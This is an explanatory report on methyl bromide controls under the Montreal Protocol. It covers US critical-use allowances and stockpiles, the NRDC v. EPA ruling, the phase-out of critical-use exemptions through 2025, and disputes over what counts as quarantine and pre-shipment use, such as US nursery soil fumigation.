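| | Critical use allowance | Critical stock allowance |
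|---|---|---|
| What it permitted | New production or import | Sale of gas from before 2005 to a critical user |
| Total for 2005 | 7,659 tonnes | 1,283 tonnes |
| Who received it | Four companies | 27 companies |
| Basis of each share | The company's share of the 1991 baseline | The company's recent stocks |

Great Lakes Chemical received 61 percent of the allowances for new supply. A company could exchange these for allowances to sell existing stock, but not the reverse. Growers received no allowances. They bought the gas from a supplier and signed a certificate, under penalty of law, that it was for an approved critical use.

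The Parties had asked governments to try to keep to the amounts that TEAP recommended for each crop, but the EPA set only two pools of new supply, one for soil treatment before planting and one for stored goods and buildings. It had no reliable data on how much each crop used, and most commenters on the point wanted growers to be able to buy wherever demand was greatest. Strawberry growers could therefore use gas that the Parties had approved based on the case for tomatoes.

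The EPA read the Parties' restriction on stocks as applying only to crops on the critical-use list, so growers of other crops could buy stockpiled methyl bromide without any limit under the rule. Oddly, this meant the cap applied to farmers whose need the Parties had accepted but not to those who had never tried to prove a need. Some onion growers in the south-east told the EPA that they had not applied for an exemption because they intended to rely on stocks.

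Industry and environmentalists objected to the rule for opposite reasons. Nine commenters argued that the EPA had no legal power to restrict the use of stocks. Others said that companies should sell everything they held, except gas meant for developing countries, before anyone produced more. Of the 15,231 comments that arrived on time, 15,176 asked the agency not to exempt any methyl bromide.

### NRDC v. EPA

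NRDC challenged the rule in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The Clean Air Act, the US law that carries out the Protocol, lets the EPA exempt critical uses only to the extent consistent with the treaty. NRDC argued that because the treaty leaves critical uses to the Parties, an exemption that violated the Parties' decisions also violated US law.

It alleged three violations by the EPA: allowing the maximum new production without subtracting existing stocks, letting growers without exemptions use those stocks, and accepting 8,942 tonnes without rechecking that this was the smallest feasible amount.

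The court first dismissed the case because it thought the risk to NRDC's members was too small to give the group a right to sue, but it changed its mind after a rehearing. An expert for NRDC estimated that the new production allowed for 2005 would cause more than 10 deaths and more than 2,000 cases of non-fatal skin cancer. The judges inferred from the statistical evidence that two to four of the group's nearly half a million members would develop cancer because of the rule, which was enough for the case to proceed.

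NRDC then lost on the main question in August 2006, when the court held in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Randolph, 2006) that the Parties' decisions are not "law" under the Clean Air Act and that federal courts cannot enforce them. The treaty sets no conditions for a critical use and only leaves the Parties to decide what to permit, which the court called an "agreement to agree". The later decisions therefore filled gaps in the treaty rather than interpreting its existing terms.

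Randolph compared the parties' decisions to a hypothetical case in which countries sign a treaty to save fuel and later agree at a meeting to lower their speed limits to 45 miles an hour. He wrote that no one would think the agreement had changed American law.

The court also had a constitutional reason for caution. If the decisions were binding in American courts, Congress would have handed lawmaking power to an international body, or allowed others to amend a treaty without the President's signature and the Senate's consent. The judges chose a reading of the law that avoided this problem, without ruling that such an arrangement would be unconstitutional. *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, observed that this part of the ruling interested other lawyers most.

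Randolph also noted that the Parties had met to set exemptions for 2006 after the EPA's rule took effect, and had neither started the treaty's non-compliance procedure nor told the United States to change its approach. He took this as a sign that they meant their decisions to be enforced through negotiation. This inference is weaker than it looks because the Parties still did not know how large the American stocks were. They could see that the EPA had allowed the full amount of new production, but not how much existing gas it had not counted.

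The ruling did not clear the United States of wrongdoing. The court did not decide whether the EPA had followed the Parties' decisions, because the outcome would have been the same either way. It also did not decide whether those decisions bind the United States under international law, which is a separate question from whether an environmental group can enforce them in an American court. And because the EPA had stayed within the agreed tonnages, the judges did not have to consider a case in which a government exceeded its cap.

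At the next meeting, other governments could still object to how the United States treated its stocks, but environmental groups could no longer ask a federal court to enforce the Parties' conditions.

### What the stock figures revealed

NRDC had been trying to find out the size of the stocks since 2004. The EPA decided that the national total was not a trade secret, but companies sued to keep it private, and the agency withheld it during the lawsuits. The appeals court ruled that withholding it was lawful. Within days, in September 2006, the companies dropped their suits and the EPA published the total. According to the EPA's announcement, reposted by The Auto Channel (2006), about 35 companies held the gas.

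The table compares the year-end stocks given in the EPA's *Other Regulatory Information* with the critical use the Parties authorised for the next year.

| End of year | US stocks, tonnes | Critical use authorised for the next year, tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 16,422 | none, as the phase-out had not yet taken effect |
| 2004 | 12,994 | 9,553 |
| 2005 | 9,974 | 8,075 |
| 2006 | 7,671 | 6,600 |
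| 2007 | 6,458 | 5,400 |

The campaigners had been right that the stocks were large, and had even underestimated them. When it sued for the data, NRDC (2004) said that companies held well over a year's supply. The stocks at the end of 2003 were almost twice the 8,942 tonnes approved for 2005. At the March 2004 meeting, an environmental group had put them at more than 40 percent of baseline, but the true figure was 64 percent. After the data's release, NRDC's *CHEMICAL COMPANIES RAKE IN MILLIONS PRODUCING UNNECESSARY OZONE-DEPLETING CHEMICAL* claimed that stocks had exceeded critical needs every year since 2005. The EPA's totals confirm this, although the projection of nearly 20 million pounds for the start of 2007 was higher than the actual 16.9 million.

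The EPA's chart of declining stocks begins with 25,528 tonnes in 1991, but that figure is the consumption baseline. The chart therefore compares one year's supply with the amount in storage, and does not show how far stocks had fallen since 1991.

Estimates of how much stockpiled methyl bromide went to growers without exemptions differed widely. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Has Been Stockpiling Banned Pesticide* put it at 2.5 million pounds in 2005, or about 1,130 tonnes. Beyond Pesticides, a campaign group, reported an NRDC calculation of up to six million pounds, or 2,720 tonnes. The EPA's figures are compatible with both. Stocks fell by 3,020 tonnes during 2005, and critical users were allowed to take 1,894 tonnes of that. If they took their full allowance, about 1,130 tonnes went to everyone else, which matches the newspaper's figure. For NRDC's maximum to be right, critical users would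 have to have taken only about 300 tonnes.

Supporters of new production argued that farmers needed a reserve. Drusilla Hufford, who directed the EPA's work on ozone, described the stocks as a cushion against a sudden interruption in supply. By 2006 the country had only one producer, Chemtura, and a manager there thought the country needed at least a year's supply in case the company's output stopped or an unexpected pest appeared. Stocks were also falling by about a fifth each year, so companies were not hoarding methyl bromide permanently. David Doniger of NRDC, who had helped negotiate the methyl bromide rules for the Clinton administration, replied that a couple of months' supply was enough. Practice in Europe supported his view, since countries there used their stocks before allowing new production.

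American growers, with and without exemptions, used about 10,700 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2005. If they had taken all of it from the 12,994 tonnes in storage at the start of the year, about 2,300 tonnes would have remained, or two and a half months' supply. Companies would have had to resume production in 2006, but they could have avoided producing the roughly 6,800 tonnes that the Los Angeles Times reported for 2005.

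This assumes that owners would have sold all their gas and that none was reserved for export or quarantine, so the real saving would have been smaller. Even so, it is hard to see why new production should not have been reduced at all. The need for a reserve might justify keeping several thousand tonnes, but the EPA never published an estimate of how much was needed.

Secrecy had also weakened other governments' review. The Parties set the American exemptions for 2005, 2006 and 2007 without the figures they needed to apply the stocks condition. They first had those figures in late October 2006, when they met in New Delhi to settle exemptions for 2008. The United States had originally requested 25 percent of baseline for 2008 and received 21 percent. For 2009 it requested 19.5 percent and received 16.7 percent. These cuts were proportionally somewhat deeper than the cut for 2007, when it requested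 29 percent and received 26 percent, but the EPA's tables do not show how much of the difference was due to stocks.

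## How critical-use exemptions ended

The Parties authorised 16,050 tonnes of methyl bromide for critical uses in 2005 and 2.85 tonnes in 2025. No government has requested any since. The totals below combine the figures for developed countries and Article 5 parties in TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024). The 2025 figure comes from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*.

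| Year | Developed countries, tonnes | Article 5 parties, tonnes | Total, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | not yet eligible | 16,050 |
| 2008 | 6,990 | not yet eligible | 6,990 |
| 2011 | 2,343 | not yet eligible | 2,343 |
| 2014 | 484 | not yet eligible | 484 |
| 2015 | 412 | 333 | 745 |
| 2016 | 270 | 388 | 658 |
| 2017 | 35 | 255 | 290 |
| 2020 | 34 | 55 | 89 |
| 2022 | 34 | 10 | 44 |
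| 2023 | 34 | 19 | 53 |
| 2024 | 3.9 | 0 | 3.9 |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 0 | 2.85 |

The total rose in 2015, when the Article 5 parties reached their own phase-out date and began to apply for exemptions, and again in 2023, when South Africa resumed applying after relying on stocks for a year.

These amounts were ceilings, and some governments stayed well below them. In 2005 the European Union used 2,530 of its 4,393 authorised tonnes, and Japan used 547 of 748.

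### When each Party stopped

| Party | First exemption, tonnes | Last year with an exemption | Amount that year, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 8.7 (2005) | 2006 | 7 |
| New Zealand | 50 (2005) | 2007 | 18 |
| European Union | 4,393 (2005) | 2008 | 245 |
| Israel | 1,089 (2005) | 2010 | 291 |
| Japan | 748 (2005) | 2013 | 3.3 |
| United States | 9,553 (2005) | 2016 | 235 |
| Mexico | 85 (2015) | 2016 | 85 |
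| China | 114 (2015) | 2018 | 87 |
| Argentina | 134 (2015) | 2022 | 9.7 |
| Australia | 147 (2005) | 2023 | 29 |
| South Africa | 74 (2016) | 2023 | 19 |
| Canada | 62 (2005) | 2025 | 2.85 |

Three governments made a final nomination that produced no exemption: Israel for 232 tonnes in 2011, the United States for 3.24 tonnes in 2017 and Australia for 14.49 tonnes in 2024. Canada submitted the last nomination from any country in 2024, though TEAP's *Progress Report* (2026) dates it to 2025, the year it covered.

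In the United States, the EPA gradually removed crops from its list of critical uses, including cocoa beans and pistachios by 2009. The authorised amount fell from 2,055 tonnes in 2011 to 442 in 2014 and 235 in 2016. Almost all of the 2016 amount was for Californian strawberry fields, and about three tonnes were for cured pork.

### What growers and fumigators used instead

Most growers who gave up methyl bromide turned to other fumigants, usually chloropicrin alone or mixed with 1,3-dichloropropene. Some used metam sodium or dazomet. Others relied on non-chemical methods such as steam, grafting, soilless growing and solar heating of the soil. Another non-chemical method is anaerobic soil disinfestation, in which growers add a carbon source, then wet and cover the soil so that microbes use up the oxygen and kill many pests.

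Barrier film, which had already reduced the dose of methyl bromide, also made the substitutes effective at lower doses. This let growers in the United States treat more land within the local limits on the substitute 1,3-dichloropropene. Within a few years, vegetable growers in the south-eastern states were using barrier film on more than 20,000 hectares.

Mattner and colleagues' *Critical challenges for the phase-out of methyl bromide* (2014) reports that Australian strawberry fruit growers generally harvested about as much with the substitutes as they had with methyl bromide. But diseases caused by previously obscure fungi, such as *Macrophomina*, became more common.

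In buildings, sulfuryl fluoride was the main replacement for methyl bromide, though some fumigators used heat. South Africa approved sulfuryl fluoride for mills and houses in 2018 but kept requesting methyl bromide for houses, mostly because lenders could require a certificate of treatment against wood-boring beetles before a sale. The eggs of one of these beetles are hard to kill with sulfuryl fluoride and may need a higher dose than usual. Sulfuryl fluoride is also a greenhouse gas, with a warming effect that TEAP puts at 4,480 times that of carbon dioxide.

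### Strawberry runners on Prince Edward Island

The last exemption was for a single grower of strawberry runners on Canada's Prince Edward Island, where the province still ruled out other soil fumigants because of concern about groundwater. TEAP gives the following requests and approvals.

| Year of use | Requested, tonnes | Approved, tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 6.840 | 6.840 |
| 2007 | 7.995 | 7.995 |
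| 2009–2010 | 7.462 a year | 7.462 a year |
| 2011–2012 | 5.261 a year | 5.261 a year |
| 2013 | 5.596 | 5.261 |
| 2014–2020 | 5.261 a year | 5.261 a year |
| 2021 | 5.261 | 5.017 |
| 2022 | 5.017 | 5.017 |
| 2023 | 5.017 | 4.650 |
| 2024 | 3.857 | 3.857 |
| 2025 | 2.850 | 2.850 |

The approved amount did not change from 2011 to 2020. The grower had already cut the dose from 50 to 20 grams per square metre, the dose MBTOC accepted for certified nurseries. At that dose, 5.017 tonnes was just enough for the 25.1 hectares in the request for 2023. Any large further cut therefore required a different way of growing the plants.

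The grower tried raising the plants without soil. TEAP's *Evaluation of 2022 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2022) describes the results. Drought, hail and crows spoiled the first two years of outdoor trials. The next two years produced good plants, but up to three weeks late, so the grower risked missing the market. In 2019 the grower built an experimental greenhouse. The next year, a plant grown indoors cost 13 cents to produce, excluding the cost of the greenhouse, compared with 7 cents outdoors.

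Each mother plant had to yield about 40 runner tips to match the outdoor cost. The average yield rose from 28.7 in 2020 to 35.2 in 2021, and the cost per plant fell to 10 cents.

In 2022 MBTOC delayed Canada's request for 2023 because the country's phase-out strategy dated from November 2005 and did not set out how it would end its critical uses. The committee also noted that Canada had had more than 20 years to develop soilless production. The Parties later approved 7 percent less than Canada had requested. In 2023 Canada committed to a further cut for 2025 and did not intend to request anything for 2026, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/15*.

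By 2024, the Canadian government considered indoor production a suitable alternative and no longer accepted its extra cost as a reason for delay. TEAP reported that the grower could not expect to recover the cost of the greenhouses until 2031. Production had become cheaper, but the government had also changed its view of how much extra cost the grower should bear. MBTOC supported the full 2.85 tonnes of methyl bromide for 2025 as the last step.

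The groundwater objection had meanwhile become harder to defend. Annual tests of the island's wells since 2015 had never detected methyl bromide or chloropicrin, with a detection limit of five micrograms per litre. The province authorised a trial of pure chloropicrin but reserved the final decision. In June 2025, Canada's pesticide regulator cancelled the use of methyl bromide on soil before planting, Farms.com reported in *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025). The government had already promised to stop requesting exemptions for it.

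### Toolangi's wait for methyl iodide

Australia's remaining exemption was also for strawberry runners, grown by ten nurseries on 119 hectares at Toolangi, in Victoria. From 2009 to 2023 the Parties authorised between 29 and 30 tonnes nearly every year. The growers had a stronger technical case than Canada's. Toolangi's cold, heavy clay holds substitute fumigants for a long time, and the residues can damage the young plants. Mattner and colleagues put the resulting losses at up to 40 percent.

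Methyl iodide worked as well as methyl bromide in trials, but Australian growers could not legally use it. *Maintaining biosecurity standards*, a report from the growers' research body Hort Innovation, describes how methyl iodide's earlier withdrawal from Australia disrupted the industry's plans. In 2018 the government proposed to halve its exemption request once regulators approved methyl iodide, which it hoped would happen by 2021, and to stop requesting exemptions the following year.

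The Parties authorised 14.49 tonnes of methyl bromide for 2023, half the usual amount, expecting the substitute, methyl iodide (iodomethane), to be available. But the regulator, the APVMA, postponed its decision on the substitute from January to July 2022, then held a public consultation in September (APVMA 2022). Its *Public Release Summary on the evaluation of iodomethane* (2023) includes an objection from Western Australia's health department, which thought there was too little information on the safety of using methyl iodide with chloropicrin.

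In late 2022 the Parties restored the full 28.98 tonnes for 2023, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Critical-use exemptions* (2022). The added amount equalled Australia's request for 2024, so the Parties may have applied that request to 2023 instead. They authorised nothing for 2024, and Australia did not apply for 2025.

### Why requests fell

Better alternatives explain most of the decline. By 2022 MBTOC considered that workable alternatives existed for virtually every use, and that the remaining obstacles were often national or local rules. The record of developing countries (Article 5 parties) supports this. Their exemptions started in 2015 at 2 percent of their combined baseline, while those of developed countries had started in 2005 at 29 percent. But developing countries could also draw on a decade of other countries' experience, and the Multilateral Fund had paid for many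 of their projects, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from better techniques.

The later applicants also faced a stricter review. For 2015, the Parties approved 66 percent of what Article 5 parties requested, compared with 86 percent of what developed countries requested for 2005. Argentina received 134 of the 245 tonnes it requested. A government that expected such cuts had a reason to prepare for its exemption to end.

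Yearly renewal made it easier to reduce exemptions as alternatives improved. MBTOC used the most recently approved amount as the baseline for the next request, so a government that wanted more had to explain why. But the two strawberry runner cases show that a government could renew the same amount for a decade. Annual review had little effect on requests as long as officials accepted that no alternative was available.

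The requirement to file a national strategy appears to have had some effect when MBTOC enforced it. Canada's exemption began its final decline after the committee refused to proceed with an outdated plan, although cheaper indoor production was also becoming available at the time.

MBTOC was more lenient with South Africa in the same year. The country had supplied no detailed plan, and MBTOC believed sulfuryl fluoride could replace methyl bromide in every circumstance the request described. The committee still recommended 19 of the 20 tonnes requested, more than twice the 8.3 tonnes in South Africa's original phase-out plan, to allow an orderly transition. South Africa had promised this would be its last request, and it was. Under a strict reading of the test, the committee would have refused most of that amount, so it seems to have accepted a generous final exemption in return for a definite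 end.

The decline in exemptions somewhat overstates the decline in use, because some users could draw on stocks of methyl bromide. TEAP warns that these users might need a smaller exemption without having changed their methods. Running out of stocks would tend to increase requests, as it did when South Africa applied again for 2023. But it could also have forced growers who relied on stocks and had no exemption to change their methods.

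Higher prices probably encouraged some users to switch, but the runner cases show little sign of this. The Canadian grower, for example, was moving to a more expensive method. The evidence is clearer for quarantine treatments in New Zealand, where equipment to recapture the gas doubled the cost of using methyl bromide and made stripping the bark from logs more attractive.

### Whether the exemptions were temporary

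Critical-use exemptions lasted from 2005 to 2025, so they are hard to call temporary, especially for the people who held them. The Prince Edward Island grower had permission for 21 years and the Toolangi nurseries for 19. The worldwide trend in exempted amounts was downward, which is the usual defence of the exemptions, but amounts did not fall every year or for every user. The Prince Edward Island exemption grew by 17 percent between 2006 and 2007.

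Over the whole period, the Parties authorised about 61,800 tonnes of methyl bromide for critical uses, slightly more than developed countries had consumed in the baseline year of 1991. About 82 percent of this was for the first five years, and about 900 tonnes, or 1.5 percent, was for 2017 to 2025. If the exemptions were too generous, most of the harm came from the large early approvals, when growers were still changing methods and American companies held thousands of tonnes in storage. The small later exemptions added little to the damage to the ozone layer, though they kept in place a procedure that few governments still needed.

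In November 2025, TEAP told the Parties in *Progress of work and emerging issues* (2025) that all consumption outside quarantine and pre-shipment had "reportedly" ended. It included the qualifier because only governments that applied for critical uses had to report their stocks. In 2024, TEAP thought that roughly 1,000 tonnes might remain in storage in other countries, about 350 times Canada's last exemption.

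### Whether some use moved into quarantine

Some of the fall in critical use would not be a real reduction if growers had continued the same treatments under the quarantine exemption. The main evidence that this may have happened comes from the United States, the only Party that classes fumigating nursery soil before planting as a quarantine and pre-shipment use. Other Parties treated it as a controlled use and phased it out. According to TEAP, American nurseries may have used as much as 1,476 tonnes of methyl bromide for this in 2009. The Parties authorised 4,262 tonnes for all American critical uses that year, so a significant amount of soil fumigation was outside the critical-use totals.

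This does not show that growers moved from one exemption to the other. That would require evidence that nurseries' quarantine use rose as their critical use fell, and TEAP has no accurate figures for the years since, though it believes the nursery use has declined. Even so, the requirements clearly differed. Canada had to justify less than three tonnes for its runner nursery in 2025, while American nurseries could fumigate soil under an exemption that required no request. TEAP planned to discuss the technical justification for classing such soil treatments as quarantine in its 2026 assessment.

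## What counts as quarantine and pre-shipment use

American nurseries could fumigate soil without asking the Parties because Article 2H exempts methyl bromide used for quarantine and pre-shipment from the phase-out. The clause dates from 1992 and defines neither term. According to UNEP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Quarantine and Preshipment Taskforce* (2009), the record of the 1992 meeting contains no definitions either, and the Parties left them to a later meeting. They defined the terms between 1994 and 1999, but governments have applied the definitions differently.

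### Why the Parties left these uses out

The Parties exempted quarantine and pre-shipment use to keep foreign pests out without halting trade. No substitutes were ready in 1992, and each replacement needed testing and approval for a particular product and place. An exporter who gave up methyl bromide might lose any market that required it. Countries that earned much of their export income from treated goods had the most to lose. In Decision VI/11, the Parties wrote of avoiding "new non-tariff barriers to trade".

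The exempt amount also looked modest. UNEP puts it at about 10 percent of world methyl bromide consumption at the time. *Methyl Bromide: Quarantine and Preshipment Uses* (2008), a brochure by the secretariats of the Montreal Protocol and the International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC), puts it at over 15 percent. The IPPC is a 1951 treaty to stop the spread of plant pests.

A pest that gets past quarantine can be very expensive. New Zealand spent NZ$94 million on campaigns to eradicate tree-eating moths. For the United States, UNEP cites one estimate that 79 foreign species did $97 billion of damage between 1906 and 1991, and another that foreign species do $137 billion of damage every year. These estimates are too far apart to be much use for calculation, and they include species that arrived by routes fumigation could not have blocked. But they explain why plant-health officials were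 reluctant to give up a treatment they had relied on for decades.

### The two definitions

The Parties defined quarantine use in 1995, in Decision VII/5. A quarantine application is a treatment that stops quarantine pests, including diseases, from entering an area, settling there or spreading, or that keeps them under official control. A quarantine pest must be potentially important to the area at risk and either absent from it, or present but not widely distributed and under official control. A national plant, animal, environmental or health authority must carry out or authorise official control.

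No species is a quarantine pest everywhere. For example, a beetle that is common in the exporting country may be a quarantine pest in the importing one.

A pre-shipment application is a treatment against non-quarantine pests in the 21 days before export. It must meet an official requirement of the importing country or an "existing" official requirement of the exporting country. The 1995 definition required treatment directly before export but gave no number of days. The Parties added the 21-day limit in 1999, in Decision XI/12. The official requirement can come from any authority that counts for quarantine, or from one responsible for stored products.

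Quarantine and pre-shipment treatments are easy to confuse because most quarantine treatments for international trade also take place before shipment. The category depends on the target pest. Fumigating a cargo the day before it sails to kill a quarantine pest of the destination is a quarantine treatment, so the 21-day limit does not apply. Pre-shipment treatments mainly target common insects that spoil stored goods and may already live in both countries. They only have to leave the cargo "practically free" of pests, whereas a quarantine treatment has to eliminate the regulated pest.

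The word "existing" has also caused disagreement. It applies only to the exporting country's requirements, presumably because the Parties wanted to stop governments from writing new rules to qualify their own exports. Under a decision diagram in the two secretariats' brochure, an exporting country's requirement counts only if it was in force before 7 December 1995. The EPA considered four possible cut-offs and in 2003 chose the loosest, under which a requirement counts if it exists when the fumigator applies the gas. All eight commenters on the point wanted this, and some argued that the government might need to respond to new pests. But a new pest under official control would normally fall under the quarantine half of the exemption. On the EPA's reading, the word "existing" adds almost nothing, since nobody can fumigate to meet a requirement that does not exist.

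Neither definition asks whether an alternative is available, so a treatment that fits is exempt even if another method would do the job.

### How the plant-protection treaty differs

The Protocol's definition of a quarantine pest closely follows the IPPC's, but it omits the word "economic" from the IPPC's phrase "potential economic importance." The IPPC's members have clarified that the term includes environmental harm, which makes the omission less important. The other differences are larger.

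| | Montreal Protocol | IPPC |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules protect | Plants, animals, people and the environment | Plants, both cultivated and wild |
| Whose control is official | A national plant, animal, environmental or health authority's | The national plant protection organisation's |
| Common pests in plants for planting | Not quarantine pests | May be "regulated non-quarantine pests" |
| Common pests in stored goods | Pre-shipment treatment may be exempt | Outside the treaty's direct scope |

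The broader protection in the first row affects little methyl bromide, because only about 1 percent of exempt use is for animal or human health or environmental protection. The difference in the third row has mattered more. The IPPC lets a country regulate a pest that is already widespread if its presence in nursery plants would cause unacceptable economic losses, but the Protocol has no such category.

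Three commenters asked the EPA to adopt the IPPC's wording because it was broader. The agency refused, noting that TEAP had set out the differences for the Parties in 1998 and that the Parties had kept their own definition.

Under a World Trade Organization agreement, a plant-health measure must rest on scientific evidence and go no further than necessary. The Protocol's definitions have no such test. If a government's requirement is official and the other conditions hold, the gas is exempt.

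### How governments apply the definitions

The importing country decides which pests to keep out and often sets the treatment and dose. For logs, UNEP reports that Korea may require 25 grams of methyl bromide per cubic metre, China 120 and Malaysia 128, although the temperatures and treatment times also differ. The country where the fumigation takes place then decides whether to report the gas as exempt.

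In 2008 the Parties asked TEAP to list uses that some governments classed as quarantine or pre-shipment and others did not. TEAP's task force found three that each consumed more than 50 tonnes of methyl bromide a year: coffee exported from Vietnam, rice and cassava chips exported from Thailand and Vietnam, and soil for nursery plants in the United States. The governments sent explanations, which the task force published without assessing because the Parties had not asked for an assessment. It also counted all three uses as exempt in its totals, since the governments had reported them that way.

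Canada and the United States interpret quarantine and pre-shipment use very differently. Under Canada's 2008 policy, a quarantine treatment for export qualifies only if the importing country has officially prescribed methyl bromide. Inspectors may order fumigation of goods arriving in Canada, but not as a routine precaution. Canada itself requires only one pre-shipment treatment for exports, which is for the empty holds of grain ships, and inspectors are to use a fumigant other than methyl bromide there in most circumstances.

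The EPA's 2003 rule exempts methyl bromide even when a quarantine regulation lists it as only one of several options. Exports qualify if the foreign country requires goods to be free of quarantine pests, even if it doesn't name a treatment. The agency had considered exempting only cases where methyl bromide was the sole listed option, but it accepted the argument that the alternatives work less well in some climates. All twelve commenters on the question wanted the broadest possible exemption, and the EPA described its choice as the broadest it could reasonably adopt.

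American fumigators certify their own use. To buy exempt gas, a fumigator signs a form promising, under penalty of law, to use it only for quarantine or pre-shipment. Before treatment, the owner or shipper of the goods normally supplies a letter citing the official requirement, unless an official has requested the treatment in writing. The fumigator and the owner keep the letter for three years, but neither has to send it to the EPA. Distributors report only their total sales each quarter. The EPA could therefore add up the tonnes sold, but it would have to inspect files to find out whether a particular fumigation qualified.

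The EPA estimated that the paperwork would cost the whole industry less than $53,000 a year, compared with $12 million to $17 million in yearly benefits from the exemption. It was more worried about exports. The United States was one of the world's largest producers, and exempt gas might end up in non-exempt uses abroad, so the EPA required a certificate from each foreign buyer. It also said it would remove a use from the exemption, after public comment, once it determined that alternatives were in significant international use.

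### Logs, grain and goods that stay in one country

Most of these examples come from the secretariats' brochure. The flour mill is from the EPA's rule.

| Treatment | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Oak logs in the United States, against oak wilt fungus, before export to Europe | Quarantine | The fungus is not established in Europe |
| Wheat, against common grain pests, in the week before export to Kenya | Pre-shipment | Kenya's government requires methyl bromide or phosphine |
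| Export wheat, only because the buyer's contract asks for it | Not exempt | A contract is not an official requirement |
| Citrus sent from Queensland to Western Australia, against Queensland fruit fly | Quarantine | The fly is absent from Western Australia and under official control |
| Houses in southern Queensland, against dry wood termites | Quarantine | The termites live in a few small regions and are under official control |
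| A flour mill, at regular intervals, against common insects | Not exempt | The insects are widespread, and the treatment is not for export |

Grain is the hardest of these to classify, because official rules and commercial promises can require the same fumigation. Vietnam told the Parties that exporters treated coffee, rice and cassava either at the importing country's request or to meet a pest-free standard in their contracts. A contract alone would not qualify, but Vietnam also cited its plant-quarantine decrees from 1993 and 2007, which would make the treatment an official requirement of the exporting country. Under the brochure's 1995 cut-off, the 1993 decree would count, but the 2007 decree would count only if it continued the older requirement. Thailand relied on its official quality standards, which can make an ordinary storage treatment exempt because they require exported rice and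 cassava to be free of pests.

The American rules on food produce a similar result. The EPA decided that fumigating warehouses of dried fruit and nuts to meet federal hygiene standards was not quarantine use, because the pests were already widespread in the country. But fumigating the same fruit to meet the same standards within 21 days before export counts as pre-shipment use, even though the pest and the damage to the ozone layer are the same.

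Treatment of goods that stay within one country can qualify only as quarantine use, because pre-shipment use requires an export. TEAP had advised the Parties to include officially required treatments for domestic trade. The EPA added state, tribal and local bodies to the national authorities in the Parties' definition, so a county's treatment requirement could make methyl bromide use exempt. The agency also excluded treatment of goods that do not enter or leave the United States, a state or a smaller political unit.

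### Nursery soil in the United States

Some soil fumigation is clearly a quarantine treatment and is not controversial. The pale potato cyst nematode occurs in the United States only in Idaho, where officials have been trying to eradicate it from eight fields covering about 445 hectares. They used 217 tonnes of methyl bromide in both 2007 and 2008. Some Pacific islands import soil that exporters have fumigated to kill foreign pests.

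The dispute concerns nurseries that fumigate fields before growing young strawberry plants, tree seedlings, roses or turf to sell for planting elsewhere. The United States is the only country that classes this as quarantine use. It does so when the plants will cross an administrative boundary, such as a state border. Chile at first reported soil fumigation for strawberry runners as quarantine use, but withdrew the claim after consulting its quarantine authorities.

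The American exemption rests on a 1998 amendment to the Clean Air Act. Until then, the EPA had no power to exempt quarantine and pre-shipment uses. Congress told it to exempt methyl bromide that fumigators use on "commodities entering or leaving" the country, a state or a political subdivision of a state. The fumigators had to be using it to comply with federal plant-health requirements or with an international, federal, state or local sanitation or food protection standard. The exemption also had to be consistent with the Protocol's "quarantine and preshipment provisions".

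The EPA issued an interim rule in July 2001 without first asking for comments. The American limit had just fallen to half of baseline, and the agency feared that fumigators at ports would run short. Demand could also jump without warning. When Mediterranean snails infested the port of Houston, one fumigator used 21,000 pounds of gas in seven and a half weeks, about half of what it usually used in a year.

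The rule came to cover nursery soil through a single example. Japan required imported strawberry plants to have grown in soil free of quarantine pests, so American nurseries fumigated the soil before each transplanting over a cycle of three to five years. The EPA exempted this and similar uses, although it did not know how much methyl bromide they involved and doubted that it could police them. A grower might buy exempt gas for a small nursery plot and use it on the strawberry field next to it, or sell the plants years later to a buyer somewhere with no quarantine requirement.

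The EPA's final rule of January 2003 clarified that tree seedlings and other planting stock could also qualify. The plants must be shipped with their roots to another locality for replanting, and the destination must officially require the underground parts to be free of quarantine pests. A grower who fumigates with exempt gas and then sells the plants where these conditions aren't met must compensate, either by buying and retiring allowances to produce ozone-depleting substances or by destroying a quantity of such substances that would do equal damage. The Protocol gives methyl bromide a weight of 0.6, so 1,000 kilograms of it corresponds to 600 kilograms of the refrigerant CFC-11.

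The EPA dropped its concern about neighbouring fields after three commenters said growers rarely, if ever, raised nursery plants close to other crops. That is weak evidence for dismissing a problem the agency had described in some detail eighteen months earlier.

UNEP gives the amounts that American nurseries used, from 2004 data that the US government supplied.

| Plants | Methyl bromide, tonnes |
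|---|---|
| Strawberry plants | 463 |
| Turf | 266 |
| Bulbs | 261 |
| Forest seedlings | 174 |
| Californian roses | 136 |
| Californian deciduous trees and shrubs | 127 |
| Western raspberries | 25 |
| Other | 24 |
| Total | 1,476 |

TEAP's figure for 2009 is this same total, so it describes use from before critical-use exemptions began. The classification mattered because nursery soil accounted for about three-quarters of the 1,969 tonnes of exempt use that the US government itemised in the same response to the Parties.

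Some crops appeared under both the quarantine and pre-shipment exemption and the critical-use exemption. The 2004 critical-use nomination for turf covered about 130 tonnes, and the United States was still nominating strawberry runners in 2009. So whether a nursery needed the Parties' approval could depend on where it planned to sell its plants.

### Whether nursery soil fits the definition

Exports to Japan are the strongest case for the American position. Japan's government names pests it wants to keep out, those pests travel in soil and roots, and the nursery fumigates to meet the requirement. The definition does not require that the treatment take place after harvest or that the gas touch the goods. Nursery plants also carry an unusual risk, because one strawberry runner can multiply into several million over three generations, along with any disease it had.

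The United States also told the Parties that its rules drew on guidance from TEAP and MBTOC, which it said had counted "treatment of land prior to export of crop" as quarantine or pre-shipment use. The secretariats' brochure is more restrictive. Its examples of uses that may fall outside the exemption include treating land for an export crop when the land is already free of the destination's quarantine pests. By that standard, nurseries whose fields contain such pests could still qualify, but not every field that grows plants for export would. The brochure took most of its examples from TEAP's reports of 1999 and 2002 but revised some of them, so this limit may not have been part of TEAP's original advice.

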